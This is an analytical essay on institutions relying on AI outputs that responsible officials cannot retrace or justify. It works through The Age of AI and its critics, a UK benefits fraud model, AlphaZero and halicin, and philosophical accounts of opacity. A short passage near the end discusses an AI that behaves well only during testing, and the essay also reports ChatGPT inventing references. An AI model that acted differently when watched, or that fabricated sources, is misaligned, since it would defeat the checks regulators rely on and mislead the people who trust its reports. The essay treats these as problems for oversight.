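# The Age of AI and institutional reliance on outputs that responsible people cannot reconstruct

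## What it means to rely on an answer nobody can retrace

Banks, hospitals, companies and government departments now act on the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people responsible for the resulting decisions often cannot explain how the system produced a given output. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, drew public attention to this problem in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Philosophers, lawyers and organisational researchers have studied the same problem under other names.

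In an invented case, a woman who has lost her job asks a benefits office for an advance on her first payment. A computer system estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and it gives hers a score of 0.93. The officer on duty finds nothing in her file that proves fraud or rules it out, but knows that most requests with scores this high have turned out to be fraudulent, and so signs a refusal. When the woman asks why, the officer can tell her that the system scored her request as probable fraud, but cannot tell her why it did so. The officer's manager and the engineers who built the system do not know either.

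An institution is an organisation that acts through roles and standing rules, so its decisions outlast the people who make them. If a benefits office refuses a claim, the refusal still stands if the officer resigns next week. But a person has to explain it to the claimant, because an office cannot. The responsible person is the official, professional or officer who must answer for a decision on an institution's behalf, such as the benefits officer, a doctor who signs a treatment plan or a bank manager who turns down a loan. To answer for a decision is to explain and defend it to someone entitled to ask. Whether the same person should pay compensation or be punished for a mistake is a separate matter.

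### How a learned system differs from a written rule

A benefits office can run a computer program made entirely of written rules. One rule might be to refuse any applicant whose savings exceed a fixed limit. Somebody wrote that rule for a reason. An officer can read it to the applicant, who can reply that the savings figure is wrong or that the limit is unfair.

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numbers to data rather than from rules that people wrote. For the benefits office, the data would be several years of old requests. Each comes with some facts (how long ago the applicant opened the bank account, how many other claims give the same address) and with a label recording whether staff eventually found fraud. In the simplest version the program multiplies each fact $x_i$ by a number $w_i$, called a weight, adds up the results together with one further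 adjustable number $b$, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program scores an old request, compares the score with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times, until the fit between scores and labels stops improving much, so no person picks the final weights.

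Modern systems stack many such sums in layers, with each layer's results feeding the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of image processing, where early layers may come to detect edges and deeper ones combine those edges into faces. The system learns these intermediate patterns during training, without programmers specifying them.

With one layer and five facts, an officer could look at the weights and see which fact raised the score most. With many layers and millions of weights, the office can still print out every number, but the printout will not give a reason for the score. No single weight stands for anything like "false address", because what each one contributes depends on the others. Someone who managed to follow all the arithmetic would learn that these weights and this request produce 0.93, but not whether the weights are right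 about this claimant, which is what she wants to know.

Unlike a system that returns only a score, a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text, can give reasons in words. Given the claimant's file, it might write that her address matches three earlier claims and her payslip shows an outdated tax code. An officer could have written that, but the model produces it through layered sums of the same general kind as those behind the bare score, and fluency is poor evidence that the reasons are good. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model answering immediately gave "sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, how a sugar cube fitted every clue. The better answer is coffee beans. A "reasoning" model, one trained to write out intermediate steps before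 it answers, reached that answer after trying a pencil and a candle.

These written-out steps, known as a chain of thought, improve performance on hard problems. It takes experiments to find out whether they describe what actually produced the answer. In the meantime, the benefits officer can still check details the paragraph mentions, for example by looking up the address.

### Retracing, replaying and justifying

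Reconstructing an output means recovering how or why it holds, but people who ask for this may want different things. *Retracing* an output means following the steps the system actually took from input to output. *Replaying* it means obtaining the same output again from kept records of the input, the system version and the settings. *Justifying* it means giving one's own sufficient reasons for it, however the system reached it. Variations on the officer's case show that any one of these can fail while the other two succeed.

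Suppose the office runs a large layered system and keeps careful records. A technician loads the stored request into the stored version and gets 0.93 again. The officer telephones the employer named on the claimant's payslips, learns that she never worked there, and establishes that the payslips are forged. The office has now replayed the score and justified it, and it could defend the refusal to a tribunal. But nobody has retraced how the system reached the score. For all the officer knows, it was high because of the claimant's postcode and had nothing to do with the payslips.

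Now suppose the office uses a small system with five facts and five weights. On the day of the decision, the officer can see on the screen how the score is added up, and that most of it comes from one fact, a bank account shared with two other claims. The officer looks into the account and finds one person behind all three claims. The officer has now both retraced the output and justified it. A month later, the office retrains the system on newer data and deletes the old weights. When the claimant's lawyer asks for a rerun, the new version gives 0.41, and no one can reproduce the original 0.93. The output can't be replayed because the office didn't keep the weights, but the officer's grounds for the decision are as good as before.

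Justification can also be missing. Suppose this time that the office keeps the small system's old weights. Anyone can rerun the sum and see that the score is high because the claimant moved house last month and opened a bank account in the same week. But many honest people do both at once, often because they have just lost a job, and the officer has found nothing else against her. The office therefore has no adequate reason to refuse the advance, even though it can show exactly how it came to refuse it.

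### The problem stated exactly

In the original case, the officer could perhaps ask a technician to replay the score, but that would only confirm that the system produced 0.93, which the claimant never doubted. The officer still cannot retrace the score or give a sufficient reason of their own in its place. The problem is that the output is useful enough to act on and the officer must answer for the decision, yet the officer cannot reconstruct the output in either sense that would answer the claimant's question.

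The problem arises only when all three parts are present. If the scores were no better than chance, the office would have no reason to keep the system, and its obscurity would interest only engineers. If nobody had to answer for the result, the obscurity would do little harm. A viewer who gets a baffling film recommendation can pick another film. If the officer could cite forged payslips as the reason for the decision, this would be ordinary administration done with the help of a computer.

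An output can be useful enough for one action and nowhere near good enough for another. Suppose that 5 in every 100 requests are fraudulent, and that a system picks out a group in which the rate is three times as high. That helps an office decide whose papers to check. But 85 of every 100 people in the group are honest, so an office that refused them all because of the score would wrong most of them. The invented officer's case is hard because the officer has a much stronger score to go on.

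The officer could also have relied on an experienced colleague who was good at spotting fraud, and nobody could have retraced that colleague's reasoning either, so one might object that AI changes nothing. Tshilidzi Marwala accepts much of this objection in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (May 2026), an essay on AI in government. Marwala writes that bias, rules of thumb and complexity have always made institutions hard to see into, and that AI replaces one form of opacity (a person's inability to know the steps that matter in a process) with another. But Marwala argues that people can question a human judgement, appeal against it and eventually overturn it, whereas a biased program may process millions of decisions a day, faster than anyone can contest them.

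The point about scale seems right, but Marwala goes too far in adding that someone refused a benefit by an inexplicable system has no meaningful way to appeal. An appeal body can look at the payslips and reach its own view without learning how the system produced the score. However, it cannot easily tell the claimant whether the score was a sensible reason to suspect her.

### A working system with a different design

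Fraud detection is a common use of AI in social protection, according to *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (2025), a policy paper from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a system similar to the invented one to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a learned system that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the available information for each high-scoring request and approves or declines it.

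The department found the system useful enough to act on. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment from July 2025, reports that staff confirmed fraud in the requests it flagged at around three times the rate for a random control group. The department thought that checking every applicant's circumstances before payment would be inefficient, with 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, and would burden honest claimants.

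But the British case differs greatly from the invented one, because the employee never sees the score. The employee also does not know whether the system sent the request over, since the department mixes in requests from the control group. An employee who declines a request therefore has to justify the decision on the evidence in the file rather than on an unexplained score.

The score still determines who gets extra scrutiny, and honest claimants whom the system flags wait a median of one day longer for their money. The system flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates, so the more frequent flags were no more accurate. It also flagged some age groups more often and was less often correct about them. The department concluded that the system was still reasonable and proportionate to use, and decided to retrain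 it. Under this arrangement, the employee can tell claimants why they were refused but not why the system picked them. A different person, the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, is responsible for the system as a whole.

An outsider could not work it out either, because the system's architecture, its version and the data behind it are withheld from the public record under an exemption in freedom of information law. The department may well be able to reproduce an old score from its own files, but the claimant cannot.

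The department describes this practice carefully. In October 2026 a minister told MPs that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Presumably an employee's check before payment does not count as a fraud investigation. The practice may soon spread. The department is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff again making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

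### How many organisations use AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed managers and staff in May and June and found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. The figures are compatible because, as *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out, the surveys cover different groups. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses, most of them presumably small, about the previous two weeks, while more than a third of the other survey's respondents work for organisations with revenues above $1 billion.

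Both figures cover every kind of use, including many that nobody will have to defend to a claimant. Government use is closer to the officer's situation. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which draws on survey data from 2023 and 2024, reports that 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government, with no data for Germany or the United States. In 15 of the 36, officials used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. Only 11 audited their systems after deploying them, and only 10 reported measuring the effects of their AI, so many governments are acting on outputs whose usefulness they have not established.

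## The argument of The Age of AI and its critics

Kissinger became interested in artificial intelligence by accident. Around 2015, he was about to skip a conference talk on a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, but he stayed after hearing the opening. He wrote about AI first alone and then with co-authors, and the last of these works came out in 2024, the year after he died.

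### From the 2018 essay to Genesis

Kissinger's essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in 2018, raises three worries. AI may produce results that nobody intended, as when Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, began making racist remarks. It may change how people think and what they value. And it may reach its goals but be unable to explain its conclusions. Kissinger thought the third worry raised the most difficult and important question about the future, which is what happens to people whose societies can no longer interpret the world in terms meaningful to them. He asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision.

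By the following year Kissinger was writing with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, and the tone had changed. Mind Matters' *Henry Kissinger on Why We Must Adapt to AI* (2019) quotes their joint essay, also in The Atlantic, which warned that attempts to halt AI would "cede the future" to people with more courage. *The Age of AI* repeats this warning and adds a claim absent from the 2018 essay, that declining to use a better system may come to look negligent. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reviewing the book in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), found in it none of Kissinger's earlier fear that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes than people do. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, another hostile review, reaches mostly the same conclusion, though it says that some of Kissinger's gloom survived.

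The three authors stated the problem most clearly in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal. Since the Enlightenment, they wrote, scientists had built up knowledge in steps that others could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together. A language model instead delivers an answer within seconds, and neither its users nor its makers can explain how it reached it. The authors concluded that highly complex AI adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding. They also expected authoritative-sounding text to strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence points against it.

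Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, replaced Huttenlocher as a co-author for *Genesis* (2024). The old worry remains in the new book. New York Journal of Books' review highlights the phrase "information without explanation" and describes a "Dark Enlightenment" in which people give up scientific methods and defer to an intelligence they regard much as they would a god. But much of the book is about power. Coleman, in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, found the most compelling part to be its discussion of AI companies so influential that they might count as quasi-sovereign. In an interview with the US radio network NPR, which Michigan Public carried as *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), Schmidt said that he and his co-authors had imagined an AI philosopher king ruling under a constitution. They ran into the problem of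 who would write the constitution, and Schmidt came away preferring democracy.

### The argument in steps

The argument that runs through these works has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned systems reach good results by processes that people cannot state.
2. Modern institutions rest on reasons that others can test.
3. Once a system outperforms people at a task, refusing to use it looks negligent.
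4. So institutions will act on results that they cannot justify.

The premise about reasons does not help to prove the conclusion. It only explains why the conclusion would matter, since a society that had always consulted oracles would not be troubled by unexplained results. The conclusion depends on the assumption that people can justify a result only if someone can state the process behind it. This is false in general, since an officer who finds forged payslips can justify a refusal without reconstructing how the score was produced. So the argument works only for outputs that nobody can check in some other way.

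*The Age of AI* may also oversimplify the past. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) recount in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* that researchers found most classes of antibiotic now in clinical use by screening soil microbes for substances that stopped other bacteria growing. Such a screen shows that a substance works but not how, and others could accept the result because they could repeat the test. Scientific institutions have therefore insisted on testing rather than understanding, which has often come later.

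Publishers Weekly's review of *The Age of A.I.* complained that the book repeatedly returns to two success stories, the chess program AlphaZero and the antibiotic halicin. The original papers on both are public, so readers can check how well these examples support the book's argument.

### AlphaZero and what people can learn from it

AlphaZero came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, together with a forecast of the game's result, $v$, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. A search procedure uses these to try out many continuations, and returns an improved set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.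 The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the actual result, $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the forecast is wrong, and the second grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The last term discourages large weights, and no part of the procedure requires a reason.

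Kissinger's account of the results is broadly right. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. But generating the practice games for those four hours took 5,000 specialised chips, and the version that played the match had trained for more than twice as many steps as AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing which positions to examine. That choice depends on weights learned in training rather than written by people.

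Kissinger also said that AlphaZero played in a style new to chess history. That is only partly true, because it discovered all twelve of the most common human openings and played them often during training. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used positions from 100,000 recorded games to test whether a simple weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could predict human chess concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For many concepts it could, at least in part. The method finds correlations, so it can't establish that AlphaZero uses these concepts to pick its moves, and the researchers said they were far from a complete understanding of the system.

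In 2018 Kissinger had asked whether the strange new moves in Go were beyond the human brain, or whether people could learn them now that a machine had demonstrated them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, put much the same question to the test in chess. They collected cases in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each case they looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ in the network's internal numbers $\mathbf{z}$ along which the preferred line (+) scored at least as high as the rejected line (−) at every step $t$:

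$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v}_c \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$$

To keep irrelevant material out of a concept, the researchers minimised the sum on the left, which favours directions that use few of the numbers. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system improve and it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

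Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports that all four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, so the smallest gain probably amounts to one extra correct answer. Some of the improvement could also come from practice, because each player's score was compared with their own earlier score. Teaching also failed in some cases. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can learn at least some of the concepts AlphaZero uses.

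The result is weaker evidence that people can *state* AlphaZero's concepts. In one position, most players would continue their attack on a weakened king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned from examples, as an apprentice does.

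Other chess networks may be harder to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined one that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for its superior play.

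The premise that people cannot state how these systems reach good results is roughly true of chess today, but further research might change that. For most institutions, the obstacle is practical. A benefits office, for example, lacks the full access to the network that the chess researchers had, and it has no equivalent of their pupils, who were some of the best players alive.

### Halicin and the hundred million molecules

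Schmidt told the halicin story at a Council on Foreign Relations event in December 2021. In the Council's transcript, *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he describes scientists who wanted to go through 100 million compounds. They built one network to generate candidate antibiotics and another to grade them by how much they differed from existing ones. Kissinger then interrupted, "But they didn't know why." In its description of *The Age of AI*, the publisher similarly says that an AI found the drug by analysing molecular properties that human scientists did not understand.

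The paper reporting the discovery tells a different story. Stokes and colleagues began in the laboratory, by measuring whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a network on the results to predict, from a molecule's structure, the probability that it would do so. The network generated no molecules. It scored existing ones, and the researchers then tested some of those with high scores:

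| Collection | Molecules scored | High scorers tested | Stopped bacteria growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Repurposing Hub, where halicin came from | 6,111 | 99 | 51 |
| WuXi anti-tuberculosis library | 9,997 | 200 | 0 |
| Part of the ZINC15 database | 107,349,233 | 23 | 8 |

Halicin came from the smallest collection, which consists of molecules that researchers were already investigating as treatments for human diseases. It had been a candidate drug for diabetes. The hundred million molecules were part of a later stage of the work, which produced eight other compounds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a review article from 2026, still makes the same mistake, describing the network that found halicin as having screened over 100 million molecules.

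Kissinger's remark conflates why the network gave halicin a high score with why halicin kills bacteria. Nobody retraced the network's scoring, but Stokes and colleagues did investigate how the drug works. They observed which genes the bacteria switched on and off in response to it, and found that it worked less well in more alkaline surroundings. Their evidence suggests that halicin collapses the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which is part of the energy supply that a cell needs to stay alive. They also gave it to four mice with *C. difficile* infections, and all four were clear within 96 hours. The strength of this evidence does not depend on how the molecule was chosen.

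The network made a real contribution, because it ranked halicin 89th, just high enough for the researchers to test it, while four of the five other models they compared ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. But the network gave them only a suggestion, which they justified by ordinary means before relying on it. Halicin is therefore a poor example of an institution acting on a result that it cannot justify.

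Chess is not a much better example, because anyone can see who won. The argument of *The Age of AI* is stronger when someone must decide before the output can be checked, or when it can never be checked, as when an officer has only a score of 0.93 and an inconclusive file.

### Whether refusing a better system is negligent

The Age of AI makes a cautious prediction about how people will come to judge those who refuse to use AI. In a sentence quoted by The Nation, it says that once AI outperforms humans at a task, failing to apply it, "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", may increasingly appear "perverse or even negligent". Such pressure is hard to deny. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who reviewed the book for Project Syndicate in *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), gave the example of software that reads mammograms more reliably than people do. Could a patient sue a doctor who overrides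 it? If the software was right and the patient came to harm, the doctor would find it hard to defend relying on their own judgement when it was known to be less reliable.

Still, the doctor might have had a good reason. A system that is better on average can be worse for patients unlike those in its training data, and the doctor may know something about this patient that isn't in the image. The argument also depends on whether the software has the better track record, measured on cases whose right answer is known.

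The words "at least as an adjunct" cause more trouble for the argument, because the negligence claim shows at most that an institution should consult a system, not that it should defer to it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does consult one, yet its employees never see the fraud score and have to find their own grounds for refusing anyone. To conclude that institutions will act on results they can't justify, the argument needs some further pressure that turns consulting into deferring. The effort of checking every case is an obvious candidate. Competition is another, and the Wall Street Journal essay does say that rivalry within and between societies will make it harder for anyone to abstain.

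Rotenberg objected that The Age of AI treats all this as inevitable. He pointed out that assuming an outcome avoids having to argue for it, and that many governments were already trying to make AI fit human values instead of adapting their values to AI. The department's design supports him, because it shows that an institution can adopt a learned system and still choose how much to let it decide. The spread of AI since 2021 doesn't refute him, since most of the surveys count any use and can't distinguish consulting AI from deferring to it.

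Rotenberg's other main charge was that The Age of AI sidesteps the debate over transparency. He wrote that the book would have people accept, without explanation, an AI's decision to deny them credit or a job interview. That seems too harsh. According to Nye, the book argues that societies should permit AI only after its makers have shown through testing that it is reliable, and both Kissinger and Schmidt said at the Council on Foreign Relations that humans should stay in control. But Rotenberg is right that a reliability test doesn't explain a decision to the person affected. A bank could show a rejected applicant excellent test results for its AI and still be unable to say what was wrong with her application.

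Rotenberg also disputes the book's use of Immanuel Kant. By his account, The Age of AI uses Kant's view that human knowledge is imperfect to prepare readers for machines that know a reality beyond human perception. Rotenberg replied with Kant's essay on enlightenment, which urges people to have the courage to use their own understanding and warns against guardians who impose their judgement on others. Kant could consistently have held both views, so quoting him does little to settle the disagreement. But the second view is more relevant to an institution, because an officer who signs a refusal based on a score is acting as that kind of guardian.

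### Whether the authors overstated what AI can do

The Nation's review instead questioned whether AI is as capable as its promoters say. If it is much less capable, institutions have no good reason to defer to it. The reviewer noted that chess and Go are tightly limited and far simpler than driving a car, and described a CNN reporter who had to stop a self-driving Tesla from steering into an oncoming truck. GPT-3, the language model that impressed the authors, often gave silly, wrong or racist answers. After a couple of decades of following AI, the reviewer had come to expect promises of a vast payoff that was always still to come.

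The criticism about games was fair. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. But the criticism has failed as a forecast, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were much closer to the truth about where the technology was going. As of late 2026, general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

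The review also quotes a warning from the computer scientist Jonathan Bennett that has held up better. Bennett thought the real danger was that people would become convinced that AI had superhuman powers and hand over reasoning tasks it could not perform. An institution can easily overrate its own system even when AI in general deserves its reputation. A model's success in mathematics is little evidence that a particular fraud score is any good, and most of the governments in the OECD's survey did not report measuring the effects of the AI they use.

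### The authors' remedies

The remedies changed along with the argument. In the 2018 essay, Kissinger wanted a commission and asked AI developers to consider his questions in their engineering work. *The Age of AI* keeps the commission and adds professional certification, compliance monitoring and auditing. Nye agreed with the general direction and thought regulators should be stricter where more is at stake, for example with cars than with entertainment apps. But he wanted more detail on how to achieve any of it.

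Rotenberg's more specific objection to licensing was that a system may behave well only during testing. Volkswagen rigged its cars to meet emissions rules only in testing mode. Uber evaded the authorities with Greyball, a tool that used data from the company's app. Rotenberg asked readers to imagine what a sophisticated AI could do if its training data included the history of enforcement actions.

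In both of his cases people designed the deception, and a simple fraud model with a few weights would be unlikely to develop one on its own. The objection is stronger for systems capable enough to recognise a test. Continuing to test them after licensing, on real cases and without signalling the test, would partly answer it. The Department for Work and Pensions does something like this with its random control group. Such testing would expose a model that had done well only in trials, but it wouldn't reliably catch rare misbehaviour, and it depends on staff being able to find out the truth about each case.

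By 2023 the authors were putting more emphasis on the people who use AI. Their Wall Street Journal essay calls for rigorous training and plenty of practice in questioning a model's answers, so that people can judge how much confidence each one deserves. They also argue that some questions should stay with humans, and that containing society's reliance on machines will take strong cultural norms rather than legal enforcement. This preference is consistent with Schmidt's earlier claim that the European Union's draft AI law would effectively kill the industry in Europe.

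Kissinger and his co-authors tried questioning a model themselves. They asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, and it listed plausible titles and outlets. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were invented. The errors were presumably easy to spot because Kissinger was among the people checking. The essay leaves open whether people can learn to question a model's answers when they don't already know the right ones. The benefits officer would need an answer to that, because even skilful questioning doesn't help much when the system returns only a number and the file contains nothing to compare it with.

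## What makes a process opaque to the person responsible for it

The benefits officer's difficulty is an example of what philosophers of science call opacity. They developed the idea largely by studying computer simulations, such as climate models. According to Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the earliest and most cited definition.

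### Humphreys's definition

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether the result deserves belief.

The process here is the route from one request to one score, not the program as a whole. If the claimant had left her date of birth blank and the program had returned an error, anybody could have followed that route, even though the same program is practically impossible to follow when it produces a 0.93. Opacity also depends on the person and the time, because an engineer may know steps that the officer doesn't, and an officer who doesn't understand a score on Monday may have had an explanation by Friday. Humphreys thought that the kind of process determines which elements are relevant,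 but people can still differ over them. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include.

Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. He thought this was true of most simulations, because their calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

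The word "essentially" can mislead because, as Greif stresses, the limits are those of particular people in real circumstances. A different kind of mind might follow the same calculation without trouble. Humphreys even allowed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a formula that solved a simulation's equations directly. Scientists would then have a shorter calculation to use, although still nobody could follow the old one. Similarly, a benefits office could replace its layered network with a system of five weights if that system turned out to be accurate enough.

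In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) found the definition unclear. To "know" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. The definition also leaves unclear what counts as an element. Beisbart's worry applies to a fraud model, for example. If each layer of the network counts as one element, there are only a few, and an engineer can look up the result of every one. If each multiplication counts, there are millions, but it is doubtful that every one matters.

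Beisbart discusses a revised definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who called a process opaque to someone who cannot survey all the steps of its justification, which in practice means checking them by hand. This definition suits a simulation, where people want to know whether the computer has solved the equations correctly, but it fits a learned system badly because the officer's doubts are about the weights rather than the arithmetic. Beisbart comes closer with his own proposal that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

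A person can see exactly how a model operates without knowing what real-world pattern it has detected, a distinction Greif takes from the philosopher Florian Boge. In the office's small system, anyone can see that a recent house move raised the score, but they may still not know what moving house has to do with fraud.

### Tying opacity to responsibility

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (large language models), the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) rewrote the definition of opacity with institutions in mind. On his definition, a process is opaque when the decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey, in a timely manner, the steps from a known input to a known desirable output.

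Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent X, who can be anybody, so almost every process is opaque to someone. Schliesser narrows X to the person who will have to answer for the result. Under that definition, the fraud model is still opaque if an engineer understands it but the officer responsible for its results does not.

The change also helps with Beisbart's objection, though Schliesser doesn't present it that way. Beisbart considered defining the relevant elements by a person's own interests, but rejected this because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care about it. An officer's duties, however, don't depend on what the officer cares about. A step matters if knowing it could change whether the officer ought to sign, or if the claimant is entitled to hear about it.

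Humphreys's t can be any moment, whereas Schliesser sets a deadline. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to the idea that people must be able to follow a computation in real time. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and logs. Creel is right about the machine's speed, but an institution's deadline depends on the decision being made. The officer needs the steps before signing, an appeal tribunal before a hearing some months later, and the head of the service before the office next retrains the model. A score can therefore be opaque to the officer at signing but no longer opaque to the tribunal by the hearing.

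The phrase "known desirable output" fits the officer's case less well, since the officer knows only that high scores are usually right. Taken strictly, Schliesser's wording excludes the cases in which opacity does the most harm, so it is better to read it as covering kinds of output that have usually proved good.

Schliesser's earlier essay *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining* (2026) adds that this ignorance usually comes from weighing the benefit of the output against the cost of surveying the steps. The office could perhaps pay analysts to spend a month on every high score, but investigating the claimants would be cheaper. So when an institution says its system is a black box, it is fair to ask how much examining it would have cost and who decided that was too much.

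### Where opacity comes from and what could remove it

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning, which Schliesser calls incredibly influential in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* (2026), traces opacity to three sources. Companies and governments keep their methods secret, most people lack the training to read code, and learned systems calculate in ways that do not match how people reason.

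Britain's Department for Work and Pensions could end the secrecy around its fraud model by publishing the details. Claimants would then need someone trained to read them. Neither step would help the invented officer, because the officer's own engineers don't understand the process either.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, makes a similar distinction based on who doesn't know how a system reached its output. Opacity is "shallow" if the people affected don't know but the institution could find out if it wanted to. In "standard" opacity, the experts don't know either, and research may not help them.

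Creel examines what puzzles even skilled people, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. They may not know which rule a program follows as a whole (Creel calls this knowledge functional transparency), how the code carries out the rule (structural transparency), or what happened on a particular run, with that machine and that data (run transparency). Having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee having the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, for instance, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. And nobody could discover by reading the code that cosmic rays had corrupted a balloon-borne telescope's data.

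Creel also applies run transparency to problems with the data. Some courts use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and these often count earlier arrests. Someone has to know how the data was produced to find out that police arrest people of some races more readily for the same crimes, because neither the rule nor the code would reveal it.

If the office records the runs of a small layered fraud model, the main thing missing under this scheme is functional transparency, because nobody can say what rule the model's weights together implement. Replaying the run that produced the 0.93 won't reveal that rule, although a different number on replay would expose a fault in the machine or the records.

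Müller's "deep" opacity concerns data rather than models. Suppose the office asks claimants to let it keep their bank records. It cannot tell them what the records might reveal, because that depends on methods nobody has invented yet and on other data that may later be combined with the records. So even if the office understood its fraud model perfectly, claimants couldn't give properly informed consent, and the office couldn't promise that the records would stay anonymous.

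Collecting less would help. In one method that Müller describes, a randomly chosen half of the people surveyed answer at random and the other half answer truthfully. For a yes-or-no question, if $p$ is the true share of "yes" and $q$ the share that the survey records, then in a large sample

$$q \approx \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 2q - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The office learns how common something is without learning for certain what any one person did.

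| What keeps people from knowing | What could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure, by law or by contract | Most readers would still lack the training |
| Lack of training | Teaching, or an independent expert | The expert may be stuck too |
| No known rule behind the weights | A simpler model, or research into the network | The simpler model may be less accurate, and the research may fail |
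| Code too tangled to map | Cleaner code, or comparison with a second program | Both programs may share a flaw |
| Faults in one machine or one set of data | Records of the run and of how staff gathered the data | The rule may still be unknown |
| Unforeseeable uses of data | Collecting less, or adding random answers | The data is less useful |

### Bicycles, experts, rulers and human calculators

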